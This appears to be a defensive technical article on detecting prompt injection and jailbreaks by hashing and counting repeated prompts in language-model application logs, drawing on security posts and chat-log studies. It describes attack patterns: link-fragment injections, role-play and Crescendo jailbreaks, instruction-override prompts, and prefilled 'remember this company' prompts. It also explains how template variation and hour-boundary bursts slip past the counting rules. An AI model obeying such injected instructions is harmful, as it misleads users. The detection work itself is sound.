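# Counting repeated prompts in application logs to detect prompt injection and jailbreaks

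## Prompt injection, jailbreaks and what applications log

Counting repeated prompts is a way to find attacks on applications that use large language models. The application computes a prompt hash for every prompt it receives and logs it with the user's identity. The hash is a fixed-length value that depends on the prompt's exact bytes, so identical prompts have the same hash. A security team can search the log for a hash that came from many users or accounts without reading the prompts.

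The method relies on attackers reusing text. Someone finds a wording that works and posts it or puts it in a script, and other people send the same words. When this happens, a defender can use repeated text in the logs to find the attackers. How much this helps depends on when two prompts count as the same and what the defender can infer from the number of repeats.

### Injection and jailbreaks

Prompt injection is input that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the application's. The injection is direct if the user types it. In a harmless example from IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?*, a user of a translation app enters an instruction instead of a sentence to translate, telling the model to ignore its directions and print a joke phrase.

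An indirect injection arrives in a document, a web page or a tool's output, and the user may not know about it. On its security blog, Microsoft describes a finance analyst who follows a link to a news article and asks an AI tool for a summary. The link ends in a fragment, the part of a web address after the # sign, which browsers do not send to the server and most people never look at. An attacker has put an instruction there telling the tool to make the summary highly negative. The tool copies the whole link into its prompt. No data leaks, but the analyst gets a slanted summary despite having done nothing unsafe.

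A jailbreak is a prompt meant to make a model produce what its safety training or policy forbids. Abhi Singh and Umesh Nagdev, who work on AI security at Microsoft, sketch a mild three-turn example in *Building Security Observability Into Your Code* (2025). A user asks a chatbot about its capabilities, proposes a role-play game two minutes later, and three minutes after that asks what a character who ignores safety rules would say. An attacker can try this on a model with no application around it, so a jailbreak need not override any developer's instructions.

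Sources disagree about whether jailbreaking is a form of prompt injection. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, counts it as one in *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*. SC Media reports that OWASP tied injection closely to jailbreaks in 2023 and separated direct from indirect injection more clearly by 2025. OWASP's 2026 edition makes jailbreaking a subset of direct injection, according to Respan (2026), a company that sells testing tools for AI agents. IBM calls jailbreaking and prompt injection different techniques.

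OWASP's definition is also wider than the one above. As reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), it covers any input that alters the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend, including input that a legitimate user supplies by accident. For someone reading logs, the dispute over jailbreaks matters less than the distinction between direct and indirect injection. Direct injections and typed jailbreaks both appear in the user's message, which is the part of a request that security logs are most likely to cover, while indirect injections usually appear elsewhere.

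It is hard to say how common these attacks are. The top ten that OWASP (2026) published on August 3 again ranks prompt injection first, mostly because of a community vote. The project also collected 7,714 real incidents and classified 6,639 of them, and Respan reports that injection would drop out of the top ten if it were ranked by raw incident counts. The project leads think this is because teams defend hard against injection, so fewer clean cases reach a public database. That may be right, but the counts would also be low if many injections went unnoticed because nobody had logged them, and Microsoft warns that attacks in natural language can leave no obvious trace.

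### Template and payload

Many attack prompts consist of a reusable template and a payload. The template sets up the role-play or countermands the application's instructions, and the payload is the particular request inserted into it. The division was easy to see on JailbreakChat, a website that collected jailbreaks in 2023 and that researchers later used as a data source. Many of its entries contained a bracketed placeholder with the words "insert prompt here", which visitors replaced with their own question before pasting the text into a chatbot.

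If two visitors each add a different ten-word payload to a 300-word template, their prompts share about 97% of their wording. Their prompt hashes are still as different as those of two unrelated prompts, because changing one byte produces a new value. The hashes match only if both visitors insert exactly the same payload or both leave the placeholder unfilled. So attackers may share a template widely while few send the same complete prompt, which is the main difficulty for any method that looks for exact copies.

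Some attacks do not separate the override from the request. The joke in the translation app combines them in a single sentence, so anyone who reuses it copies both.

### One request and its traces

Singh and Nagdev (2025) point out in *Securing GenAI Workloads in Azure* that a single request to a language model contains much more than the user's message. For the analyst's request for a summary, the application starts with a system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. It adds any earlier turns of the conversation and then the user's message, which here amounts to "summarise this article". It fetches the article and places the text in the prompt along with the link. If the model can use tools, such as a search engine or a calendar, the application also feeds their results back to the model, perhaps several times, before the model generates its response.

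All of these parts reach the model as one stream of tokens, the word fragments it processes. Respan notes that nothing in that stream enforces a boundary between trusted and untrusted parts. An instruction in a web link can therefore have the same effect as one from the developer.

An ordinary web log records almost nothing about the content of a chat. Singh and Nagdev show a typical line, which contains a time, a request to the chat address, a success code, a count of 1,247 tokens and a user name. They imagine an incident behind that line in which the model drew on internal market analysis, its answer included an unreleased product plan, and the user pasted the answer into an email to an outsider.

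Security logging goes further, though designs differ in what they keep. Singh and Nagdev record a hash of the user's message, its first 80 characters and the length of the response. They advise against storing full prompts that contain personal data, complete responses that may be confidential, or conversation histories in plain text. Ayenson built a proxy at Elastic, a search and security software company, and describes it in *Embedding Security in LLM Workflows*. The proxy sits between the application and the model, forwards each request, and stores the last message and the response in full. Neither design stores the system prompt or earlier turns alongside each new message. The logs include retrieved documents and tool results only if the application has pasted them into the message being logged.

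In the case of the analyst's poisoned link, the user's message is "summarise this article", so its hash matches every innocent request in the same words. The application could instead hash the assembled prompt, including the link, but any change to the system prompt, the history or the article would also change the hash. If a hash of the link did recur across many users, those users would be the attacker's targets.

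### The log record

A structured log record stores data in named fields, which a program can sort and count far more easily than free text. The table lists the fields from Singh and Nagdev's design that matter most for counting.

| Field | What it holds | What an analyst does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | When the application wrote the record | Puts events in order, looks for bursts |
| Request ID | A fresh identifier for each request | Joins the records of one request |
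| Session ID | An identifier for the conversation | Reconstructs an attempt over several turns |
| User ID | The account behind the request | Counts distinct users |
| Source address | The network (IP) address of the request | Checks whether several accounts share an origin |
| Prompt hash | A value computed from the user's message | Finds copies of the same message |
| Prompt sample | The first 80 characters of the message | Sees what sort of text a hash stands for |
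| Filter result | Pass, fail or unknown | Separates prompts that a content filter stopped from those it let through |

In this design, the application writes one record when a request arrives and another when the model has answered, both with the same hash, so an analyst who counts lines will count each request twice. Counting distinct request IDs avoids this.

The demonstration code makes the user ID from the first eight characters of the session ID, so a person who opens five sessions looks like five users. A distinct-user count, the number of different users who sent a prompt, would then be a count of sessions. Singh and Nagdev tell developers to take the identity from the user's login token in production, which is necessary for counting users.

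The count misses some requests. The same code's rate limiter allows a user 20 requests a minute, then refuses further ones for five minutes, and it logs those refusals without a prompt hash. If a script sent hundreds of copies from one account, the count would include only a fraction of them. When the application's validation step rejects a prompt, the record has a hash but no user ID. Its authors describe the code as a set of stubs, so a developer would need to fill these gaps.

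The design calls for a sanitised prompt sample, but the code only cuts the message after 80 characters, so a name or a password near the start would go into the log. The samples also have an unplanned use, because they match when two attackers put different payloads at the end of the same long template, even though the hashes differ.

The records then go to a security information and event management (SIEM) system, which gathers logs from across an organisation, runs stored queries over them and raises an alert when a query finds a match. Singh and Nagdev, whose hashing code and queries are a form of exact counting, list several patterns for Microsoft's SIEM, Sentinel, to search for, including repeated failures by one user and the same prompt hash from different addresses. Because the record holds a user ID and an address, the analyst who receives the alert can suspend the account or look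 for other sessions from that address.

Logs can also be searched for a single sender who tries many different prompts. One query by Ayenson looks for any connection that has sent more than 50 requests in an hour, with more than ten distinct prompts among them, which may mean that someone is trying many variations. Counting repeated prompts instead looks for the same prompt from many senders, so either search may well miss an attacker that the other finds.

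### Blocking and later detection

A defender can block a prompt before the user gets an answer, using a filter that examines the request so that the application can refuse it. They can also detect the prompt in the log, minutes or days after the model has responded.

Blocking can prevent harm, but the filter has to classify each request quickly, often without seeing any others. Its false positives block ordinary users. Blocking also gives the attacker feedback. Singh and Nagdev therefore recommend a vague error message with a request ID, because an attacker who is told the forbidden phrase can leave it out next time.

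Detection from logs comes too late to stop an answer, but it lets the analyst compare a request with everything else in the log. This helps detect attacks that can't be recognized from a single message. Ayenson tried Crescendo, a jailbreak that moves gradually from innocent questions to a forbidden one, and found that OpenAI's content filter caught an early message but let the conversation through after it changed direction. The records of the whole session could still be searched. Ayenson also argues for raising alerts on attacks that a filter blocks, because otherwise the security team won't know that anyone tried.

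Counting can detect a new attack only after it has been repeated. The first copy has a count of one, like any other new prompt, and some of the later copies may have succeeded by the time the attack stands out. Once an analyst has confirmed that a hash belongs to an attack, the application can refuse that exact text. That confirmation is uncertain. Singh and Nagdev describe the same hash from several users or addresses as a repeated attack pattern, but they give no figures for how often such a match turns out to be an attack.

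## Counting exact copies with a hash

In October 2025, Singh and Nagdev published a function that computes the prompt hash and the code that logs it. *Part 3*, which Singh posted in December as singhabhi (2025), adds queries that search those logs in Sentinel. One query counts the records for each hash over 14 days. Another raises a high-severity alert when five or more users send the same hash within an hour.

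Both queries use exact matching, so they count two prompts as the same only if every byte is identical. Neither post gives results from a live application, so a reader has to judge the method from the code.

### What a hash guarantees

The function converts the user's message to bytes in UTF-8, the usual encoding for text, and hashes them with MD5. It writes the 128-bit result as 32 hexadecimal digits.

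Because the same bytes always give the same hash, an analyst can hash a known attack text today and search for that hash in last month's log.

Prompts with the same hash are almost certainly identical. There are more possible texts than 128-bit values, so some different texts must share a hash. The chance of an accidental match among *n* different prompts is about *n*² divided by 2¹²⁹. For a billion prompts, that is less than one in 10²⁰, which an analyst can ignore.

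Someone can still produce such a pair on purpose. The Crystal programming language's *class Digest::MD5* warns that MD5 is no longer secure and recommends SHA-256, a newer algorithm. The manual page *md5sum* says that people know how to modify certain files so that they pass as valid under MD5, but it describes finding a file with a given MD5 value as infeasible.

The weakness matters little for counting. A forged match would put two different prompts in one group and make it larger, but an attacker who wants to go unnoticed needs smaller groups. Still, a developer can move to SHA-256 by changing one line. The new values have 64 digits and can't match any old ones, so every count restarts from zero unless the application logs both hashes for a couple of weeks.

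Ruby's *module Digest* describes hash functions as one-way, meaning that it is easy to compute a hash from a message but infeasible to recover the message from the hash. A log can therefore hold hashes in place of sensitive text, although anyone with access to the log can hash a guess and compare.

MD5 splits the message into 64-byte blocks, padding the last one, and keeps a running state of four 32-bit numbers, which it updates in 64 steps per block. Each step mixes three of the numbers and adds the result to the fourth, along with four bytes of the message and a constant. It then rotates the bits of the sum by a set distance and adds one of the other numbers. Crystal's documentation lists the distances, which begin with 7, 12, 17 and 22 bits. Each step uses the output of the previous one, so a change to one byte of the message soon affects all four numbers. After the last block, MD5 joins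 the four numbers to form the hash.

The effect is easy to see with a three-letter text and the same text with a line break after it, which adds one byte.

| Text | MD5 value |
|---|---|
| foo | acbd18db4cc2f85cedef654fccc4a4d8 |
| foo and a line break | d3b07384d113edec49eaa6238ad5ff00 |

The two values agree in 3 of their 32 digits and differ in 63 of their 128 bits, which is about what you would expect from two random numbers.

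### A placeholder and a stray line break

Both Microsoft posts use the second value in the table as the prompt hash in their sample log records. In a note attached to McGrath and Andersen's *md5 sha1 sum*, the source file of a small hashing tool, a contributor gets the same value by writing "foo" to a file with the `echo` command, which adds a line break, and running the standard `md5sum` tool on the file. The hash in the posts is therefore almost certainly a placeholder that somebody made with a similar command.

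Singh and Nagdev print the same hash beside an instruction to reveal the system prompt and a harmless question about securing Azure workloads. Because the two records have different source addresses, they match a pattern that the post lists as suspicious, one hash from several addresses, even though the prompts plainly differ. This does no damage in a tutorial, but anyone who loads the sample records to test a query will get a false match.

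An added line break can also cause an analyst to miss copies of a prompt. In a bug report to GNU (2014), the free-software project that maintains `md5sum`, a programmer complained that the tool gave a different value for the word "test" than every online generator did. The reply explained that the programmer's command had added a line break to the input. An analyst who hashes a published jailbreak in the same way will find no matches in the log and may conclude that nobody has used it. It is safer to run the application's own hash function on the text, once with a final line break and once without, since users who paste a prompt may or may not copy the break.

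The application hashes each message exactly as it arrives, so changing a letter's case, adding a space at the end or replacing a straight quotation mark with a curly one produces a new hash. The same code converts a copy of the message to lower case for its keyword check, so prompts that differ only in capitalization get the same result from that check but have different hashes.

### Ten requests and two queries

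Suppose an application receives ten requests in 40 minutes and writes one complete log record for each. Letters stand in for the 32-digit hashes.

| Row | Time | User | Hash | Message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:04 | 1 | B | Request to summarise an article |
| 2 | 10:11 | 2 | A | Role-play jailbreak |
| 3 | 10:13 | 3 | A | Role-play jailbreak |
| 4 | 10:16 | 3 | A | Role-play jailbreak |
| 5 | 10:20 | 4 | A | Role-play jailbreak |
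| 6 | 10:24 | 5 | A | Role-play jailbreak |
| 7 | 10:27 | 6 | A | Role-play jailbreak |
| 8 | 10:35 | 7 | B | Request to summarise an article |
| 9 | 10:41 | 8 | C | Instruction to ignore the system prompt |
| 10 | 10:44 | 9 | C | Instruction to ignore the system prompt |

The 14-day frequency query keeps every record that has both a hash and a prompt sample. It groups records with the same hash and sample, counts each group and lists the largest first. Here it returns A with 6, then B and C with 2 each.

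singhabhi offers this query for investigating a user, partly to detect someone who is testing the application's boundaries. But it neither selects a user nor counts users. The 6 beside A would look the same if one person had sent all six copies. An analyst can fix this by adding a distinct-user count to each line, or by restricting the query to one account.

The same-prompt rule counts how many users sent each prompt. If it runs at 10:50, it takes the records since 9:50 that have a hash and a user ID, and groups them by hash and clock hour. For each group, it counts the different users (DistinctUsers in the query) and the records (Attempts), and collects up to 100 user IDs and up to 100 addresses. It then discards every group with fewer than five users.

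Group A consists of rows 2 to 7. User 3 appears twice, so A has six attempts from five distinct users, the minimum for an alert. B and C have two users each, so they don't trigger one. singhabhi interprets such an alert as a sign of a bot network, an organised campaign or credential stuffing, in which attackers try stolen passwords on many accounts. Whether five users is a good threshold depends on how often innocent people send the same text.

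### What the published code does with the same requests

The log in this example has one full record per request. The published code doesn't log requests this way, and both queries depend on which fields each record contains. Suppose that Azure's content filter blocks rows 5 and 7 but allows the other copies of A, as it might if it also evaluates the earlier conversation. The model answers both B requests, and the application's keyword check rejects both C requests. The published code would then write 18 records for the ten requests.

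| Outcome | Record | Hash | User ID | Prompt sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answered (6 requests) | Request received | Yes | Yes | Ends in an ellipsis |
| | Call finished | Yes | Yes | None |
| Blocked by the filter (2) | Request received | Yes | Yes | Ends in an ellipsis |
| | Blocked | Yes | Yes | No ellipsis |
| Rejected by the keyword check (2) | Validation failed | Yes | None | None |

The two queries now give these results:

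| Hash | Requests | Frequency query | Attempts | DistinctUsers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 on one line, 2 on another | 12 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| C | 2 | Absent | Absent | Absent |

The rule counts twelve attempts for six requests. This can't cause a false alert, because the threshold applies to users, but it makes the attack look twice as large. Halving the total won't always correct this, because when a call fails from a network fault, the error record has no hash and the request is counted only once. Counting distinct request IDs instead gives the correct total of six.

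The frequency query avoids most of the double counting by luck. The record for a finished call has no sample, so the query ignores it. A blocked request leaves two records with samples, and the code adds an ellipsis only to the first sample. The query groups by hash and sample together, so A appears on two lines.

The analyst should group by the hash alone, count distinct request IDs and keep one sample for display. Writing the sample the same way both times would make the count worse, because both records of each blocked request would then fall into one group and A would show 8 instead of 6. The ellipsis carries no information, since the code adds it even to a message shorter than 80 characters.

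C is missing from both results. The record of a rejected prompt has no request ID and lacks the user ID that the rule requires. The code supplies a sample as `prompt_sample`, but the log formatter drops it because its fixed list of fields has the name `full_prompt_sample` instead. The frequency query requires a sample, so it skips the record too.

Because the check always gives the same verdict on the same text, every copy of a rejected prompt is missing from the logs. If 2,000 accounts had sent C, both queries would still return nothing for it. The application would have stopped those prompts, but the security team would not learn that so many accounts were trying the same attack. To fix this, the application can identify the user and create the request ID before it checks the prompt, then use a single function to build the record for every outcome. That function should also set a status.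 The post's test notes lead the developer to expect the status VALIDATION_FAILED, but the code never writes it.

### Bursts that cross the hour

The same-prompt rule can miss an attack because of when it happens. If all ten requests came 20 minutes earlier and the rule ran at 10:30, the six copies of A would arrive at 9:51, 9:53, 9:56, 10:00, 10:04 and 10:07, all within the hour before the run. But the rule groups records with the `bin` function, which, according to Microsoft's documentation, rounds a value down to a multiple of the group size. With a group size of one hour, the first three copies would go in the 9:00 group and the last three in the 10:00 group. The first group would have two users and the second three, so the rule would not raise an alert.

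Running the rule at another time doesn't help, because no run combines records from before and after ten o'clock. As many as eight users could send the same prompt within a few minutes, four before the hour and four after, without triggering the rule.

The rule already looks back only one hour, so the simplest fix is to delete the grouping by time. Microsoft also documents a variant, `bin_at`, that aligns the groups to a chosen moment. Aligning them to the time the rule runs has the same effect, because the past hour then falls in one group.

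If the rule runs once an hour, on the hour, each run still covers one clock hour, so the burst is still split between two runs. If it runs every five minutes and looks back 65 minutes, at least one run will cover the whole of any burst that fits within an hour. Several runs will report the same burst, so the security team needs to merge alerts that share a hash.

### Who counts as a user

DistinctUsers is only as accurate as the user ID, which the demonstration code takes from the first eight characters of the session ID. One person who opened five conversations could therefore trigger the alert alone.

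The same shortcut can also count different users as one. Singh and Nagdev suggest testing the application with session names such as `test-session-001` and `test-session-002`. These names all start with the same eight characters, `test-ses`, so every test session counts as the same user. A developer who tested the same-prompt rule with these names would never see an alert, however many sessions they used.

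The post's sample function for reading the user ID from a login token decodes the token with the signature check switched off. Unless another component has already verified the token, a sender can put any ID in it and appear as five users or as somebody else. The developer should turn the check on. Another sample function reads the user ID from a header that a gateway adds, and uses "unknown" if the header is missing. The rule discards empty IDs but keeps "unknown", so it counts all unidentified people as a single user.

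Addresses have a similar problem. The code takes the first address in the `X-Forwarded-For` header, which is meant to record where a request came from. A sender can usually put a false address there unless the application's own gateway overwrites it, so an alert with 40 addresses doesn't prove that 40 machines took part.

### A repaired rule

singhabhi says a same-prompt alert will show a prompt sample, but the query drops that field. The alert has a hash, users and addresses, so the analyst has to look up the prompt text separately.

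The October post also suggests that busy applications log a random 10% of successful calls. In the sample code, this applies only to the record of a finished call, and the rule still works because the first record of each request also contains the hash. Sampling both records would break the rule. If five users each sent one successful copy, the chance that all five copies would appear in the log is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. An application that counts prompts therefore has to log the hash of every request.

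With the logging repaired, the rule could read as follows in Sentinel's query language:

```
ContainerLogV2
| where TimeGenerated > ago(65m)
| extend h = tostring(LogMessage.prompt_hash),
         u = tostring(LogMessage.end_user_id),
         r = tostring(LogMessage.request_id),
         s = tostring(LogMessage.full_prompt_sample)
| where isnotempty(h) and isnotempty(u)
| summarize Users = dcount(u), Requests = dcount(r),
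            Sample = take_anyif(s, isnotempty(s)) by h
| where Users >= 5
```

The `summarize` line groups requests by hash, counts the distinct users and request IDs in each group, and keeps one non-empty sample. For the ten requests, it returns a single row for A, with five users and six requests, whether or not the burst crosses an hour boundary. C now has two users, which is too few for an alert, but an analyst who lowers the threshold would see it.

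### One template with many payloads

These repairs make the counts correct, but two prompts still match only if their hashes are equal. Suppose 200 people use one jailbreak template in the same hour and each inserts a different payload. The application computes 200 different hashes, each from one request by one user. The frequency query lists them at the bottom, with every other prompt that was sent once. The same-prompt rule forms 200 groups and discards them all. Lowering the threshold can't help, since a threshold of one user would flag every prompt in the log.

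The number of alerts depends on how varied the payloads are. If the 200 people choose at random among 20 payloads, each hash has about ten users on average, and nearly all of the 20 will reach the threshold of five. With 100 payloads, each hash has about two users on average, and only about five of the 100 will reach it. Even one alert is useful, because the analyst can read the sample, recognise the template and search for other records that begin the same way. In practice people probably prefer some payloads to others, which would make at least one alert more likely than if they chose at random.

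The frequency query groups by both hash and prompt sample, so it doesn't combine the 200 even though their samples match. Grouping by sample alone would put them on one line with a count of 200, but it would also merge unrelated messages that open with the same standard form, and it would fail to group prompts from a template that places the payload first.

Exact comparison causes the same problem in another of singhabhi's queries, which checks prompt samples against a public list of forbidden questions. These questions are payloads, and if a user places one after a long template, the sample contains only the template. If a user sends the question alone, the first log record adds an ellipsis to it, so the texts still differ. The query can match only a question of 80 characters or fewer, sent alone, in the record of a request that the content filter has already blocked.

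### Which text to hash

A developer also has to decide what text to hash. Singh and Nagdev's code hashes only the user's new message, not the system message or the earlier conversation. This is sensible for typed attacks, because people who paste the same jailbreak have different earlier conversations.

Hashing each message separately loses the order of an attack that takes several turns. In the role-play example from the same post, the first message asks what the chatbot can do, and many innocent users will send the same words. An application could compute a second hash that covers all the user's messages in order, by hashing each new message together with the previous hash. Only users who followed the same script from the start would share that hash. It has to exclude the model's replies, because they vary between conversations even when the questions are the same. An extra message from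 the user would also break the match.

Indirect injection needs a larger change, because the attacker's words aren't in the text that the application hashes. Suppose an attacker sends a report with a hidden instruction to 30 employees, and each asks an assistant about it. Twelve type "summarise this" and the other 18 each ask a different question. The log then has one hash with twelve users, which looks like ordinary requests for summaries, and 18 hashes with one user each.

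The application can instead hash each piece of outside text as it adds it to the prompt. Each piece gets its own record with the request ID, source type, location and hash. A request that draws on five documents and three tool results would then produce nine hashes instead of one. In the example, all 30 requests would share the hash of the poisoned report.

A high count for a document may only mean that the document is popular. The same-prompt rule would raise an alert for an employee handbook that reached 500 users in a week, and for every other popular document. Document hashes are more useful for tracing an attack after someone has found it. Once an analyst identifies the hidden instruction in one copy of the report, a search for the report's hash returns every request that included the same bytes, along with each request's user and time.

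singhabhi describes the users in a same-prompt alert as compromised accounts, but here they are the attacker's targets. A security team that applied the rule to document hashes, with an automatic response attached, could suspend 30 people for opening a report. The account worth investigating is the one that supplied the document.

The developer must also choose which bytes of a source to hash. A web page may contain an advertisement or a time that changes with every visit, and a tool may return a new identifier with every result, so hashes of the whole text would never repeat. Hashing only the article's text, or only the field of the tool result that contains prose, removes much of this variation. But leaving out too much can remove the attack itself. For the finance analyst's poisoned link, the application would have to hash the full link as the model received it, including the fragment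 after the # sign.

An attacker may also plant one instruction in many different pages. The pages have different hashes because the rest of their text differs, but hashing each paragraph separately can find the shared passage. Splitting the text at paragraph breaks works better than cutting it every 1,000 characters, since one extra word near the top would shift every later cut and change every later hash. An analyst would also have to filter out cookie notices and legal footers, which recur across pages too, to notice a suspicious paragraph that appears on 50 unrelated sites.

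## When repetition is evidence of an attack

The same-prompt rule treats identical text from many users as a sign of an attack, on the grounds that attackers reuse text and ordinary users rarely send identical text. singhabhi defends only the claim about ordinary users, saying that five or more users sending the same prompt is "not normal user behavior".

Studies of attack texts and chat logs show that many attackers reuse text, but ordinary users also send identical prompts. In a large application, at least five users may send the same greeting in almost every hour. A defender therefore needs to know how common innocent repetition is before deciding whether a high count suggests an attack.

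### How jailbreaks spread online

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared online between December 2022 and December 2023. Their 14 sources were three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three websites that collect prompts and two public datasets. They identified 1,405 of the prompts as jailbreaks, relying mainly on the platforms' own labels. As a check, three people separately classified 200 jailbreaks and 200 ordinary prompts, and agreed almost perfectly.

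Shen and colleagues then looked for jailbreaks that were versions of the same text. They compared every pair by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other, and linked any two with a similarity above 0.5. A clustering algorithm divided the resulting network into 131 groups of prompts, with many links inside each group and few between groups. The researchers call these groups communities.

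About nine in ten communities had fewer than nine prompts, which came on average from two accounts on two sources over 42 days. The 11 largest communities averaged 24 accounts, seven sources and 208 days. The difference may reflect how well the prompts worked, since people have a reason to share a jailbreak that succeeds and to write new versions of it.

Jailbreaks often took weeks to spread from one platform to another. The earliest of the large communities appeared on a Reddit forum on January 8, 2023, and variants reached other forums and Discord about a month later. Websites usually came last, on average 23 days after Reddit or Discord. A defender who collects attack texts from websites would therefore get many of them late, but counting repeated prompts in the application's own log can reveal a text before any website has it.

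One community's prompts took 109 days to spread from Discord to websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. In the comments on Discord, Shen and colleagues found people asking others not to post the prompts publicly, to avoid detection. A prompt's distinct-user count stays low while only a few people have it.

These figures describe posts, so they don't show how many people sent a posted jailbreak to a chatbot or whether they changed it first. A community is also much broader than a group of exact copies, because two texts with a similarity of 0.5 have different hashes.

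### Repeated attacks in real traffic

Chat logs give more direct evidence. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to two chatbots in return for permission to publish the conversations. They gathered about a million conversations from 204,736 IP addresses between April 2023 and May 2024. Many of the jailbreaks were exact copies of texts circulating online. The researchers counted the copies and users of the seven most prominent. The last column below shows the number of copies divided by the number of users.

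| Jailbreak | Copies | Users | Copies per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narotica | 3,903 | 211 | 18.5 |
| Do Anything Now | 2,337 | 531 | 4.4 |
| NsfwGPT | 1,684 | 294 | 5.7 |
| EroticaChan | 883 | 88 | 10.0 |
| 4chan user | 408 | 56 | 7.3 |
| Alphabreak | 356 | 72 | 4.9 |
| JailMommy | 274 | 45 | 6.1 |

This is good evidence that attackers reuse text. It also shows that a prompt's popularity is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Do Anything Now had the most users, but only 16% of its copies led to a reply that a toxicity filter flagged, compared with 71% for JailMommy.

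Even so, the five-user rule might never have detected Do Anything Now on this service. The 2,337 copies over 388 days averaged about one every four hours. If they arrived at random at a steady rate, the chance that any clock hour in the whole period contained five copies is about 6%. The chance would be lower if some copies had different hashes or came from the same user, and higher if people used the jailbreak in bursts after someone posted it, as they probably did. A period longer than an hour would be safer. An average 30-day period would have contained about 41 users, or more if some people came back in a later month.

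In *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) describe a contest in which 839 participants attacked a simulated email assistant by writing emails with hidden instructions. The participants made 461,640 submissions, but only 208,095 of the texts were unique, so 55% of submissions repeated an earlier one. Teams had good reason to try the same email many times because the contest had 64 combinations of model, defence and difficulty.

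The total doesn't show whether teams copied each other, and with prizes at stake they had little reason to share. So the contest is better evidence that attackers resend their own texts than that texts spread between attackers. It also shows how much a determined attacker will vary the wording. Successful teams made an average of 89 submissions before beating a text classifier and 506 before beating a language model acting as a judge. One method of grouping the unique texts by wording left 92,615 of them, or 45%, outside any group.

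*Clio* (2024) describes Anthropic's system for grouping conversations with its Claude models by meaning. In one group, many accounts used an identical complex prompt structure for sexually explicit role-play. Staff investigated, concluded that the accounts were working together, and removed them. They acted mainly because of the coordination, since the company doesn't generally remove an account for a single violation of this kind. In another case, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic, although no single conversation broke the rules.

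Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports a larger case, in which three AI companies allegedly used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them. Their prompts included a harmless-looking request for expert data analysis, which arrived in tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts. A defender can recognise this abuse only by comparing requests, although it is neither prompt injection nor a jailbreak.

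Both reports concern repetition that turned out to be abuse. Neither gives the number of equally repetitive groups that turned out to be innocent, so we can't tell from them how likely a repeated prompt is to be an attack.

Sometimes the person who sends an attack prompt is its victim, because they clicked a link that opens an AI assistant with the prompt already filled in. In 60 days of email traffic, Microsoft (2026) found 50 different prompts in such links, from 31 companies, all of them real businesses. Many of the links were behind buttons that offered a summary. The prompt in these links contains a request for the summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools for making the buttons.

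Each company inserts its own name and web address, so one template produces many different hashes. But everyone who clicks the same button sends the same text, so that text could have a high distinct-user count in the assistant's log. Microsoft counted links in emails, so its figures show how many companies had adopted the method but not how many people clicked.

### How often ordinary users repeat each other

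Researchers usually remove duplicates from chat logs before using them, and their figures show that repetition is common. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations that 210,000 people had with a free online service in 2023. To create *FactBench* (2024), a test of factual accuracy, researchers removed 12.1% of the dataset's English prompts as duplicates. They had already excluded prompts shorter than 32 characters, so this figure leaves out most greetings.

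A later release of WildChat gives a similar result. According to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), removing conversations with duplicate hashes shrank it by 10.3%, from 3.20 million conversations to 2.87 million. Two conversations appear to share a hash only if they match throughout, so those with the same opening prompt but different replies would not count as duplicates.

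Looser comparisons find far more repetition. In the same study, a filter for frequently repeated seven-word sequences removed 76% of the remaining English conversations. *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (Schneider, Casanova Flores and Kranz, 2024) removed 62% of the English conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M by discarding opening prompts that appeared more than three times and prompts that shared their first or last 25 characters. The 25-character test is very broad, because it would match two unrelated requests that begin "Write a Python function that". But the dataset also had nearly 1,000 exact copies of one request to write a dot and wait for the next prompt.

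Studies of caching, which saves money by reusing stored answers, also measure repetition. *Closing the Operational Gap in Semantic Caching* (2026) cites earlier work that found about 33% of web searches and chat queries were repeated or similar in meaning. The rate depends heavily on the application. *Category-Aware Semantic Caching for Heterogeneous LLM Workloads* (2025) lists a stored answer as available for 55% of code-generation requests but only 12% of conversational ones. These figures include reworded questions, so exact copies must be less common. *TweakLLM* (2025) reports that, in practice, a stored answer is safe to reuse only for nearly exact matches or templates that many users share.

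A high duplicate rate doesn't always mean that many people sent the same text. *FactBench* reports that some people in LMSYS-Chat-1M sent thousands of identical prompts each. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025) reports that a few users contributed many similar prompts to WildChat. The five-user rule would ignore this kind of repetition. A defender needs to know how many innocent texts come from five or more users within an hour, and the application's own log is the best place to measure that.

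Some of the largest groups of repeated prompts come from automated tools. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) reports a single template in 81,196 WildChat conversations, about 35 times the number of copies of the Do Anything Now jailbreak that Zhao and colleagues found. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) attributes large families of near-identical WildChat prompts to programs such as image-generation and data-labelling bots. A list of the most frequent texts would therefore begin with automated requests, with jailbreaks much further down.

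The common innocent causes affect the counts in different ways.

| Cause | What appears in the log | What the defender can do |
|---|---|---|
| Greetings and short commands | Many users send the same few words every hour | Set the threshold from past counts |
| Suggested-prompt buttons | Many users send exactly the text that the developer wrote | Exempt the text before releasing the button |
| Shared templates | Users send the same long text over weeks or months | Read the text once and exempt it if harmless |
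| Class exercises | Dozens of users send a new text within minutes | Check whether they belong to one organisation |
| Retries | One user sends the same text several times | Count users instead of requests |
| Scheduled jobs | The same text arrives at fixed times, perhaps from many accounts | Label automated requests in the log |

Buttons are the clearest exception to the claim about ordinary users, because the developer gives everyone the same text to send. Retries don't affect the five-user rule as long as the application identifies users correctly.

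### A threshold that grows with traffic

Suppose that each user has a 0.1% chance of sending exactly the same greeting in a given hour, and that users act independently. With *n* users, the expected number of senders is λ = 0.001*n*. The actual number varies around λ and closely follows a Poisson distribution, which describes how often a rare event happens when it has many chances to occur. The chance of exactly *k* senders is e^(−λ) × λ^k / *k*!. Subtracting the chances of zero to four senders from 1 gives the chance of an alert:

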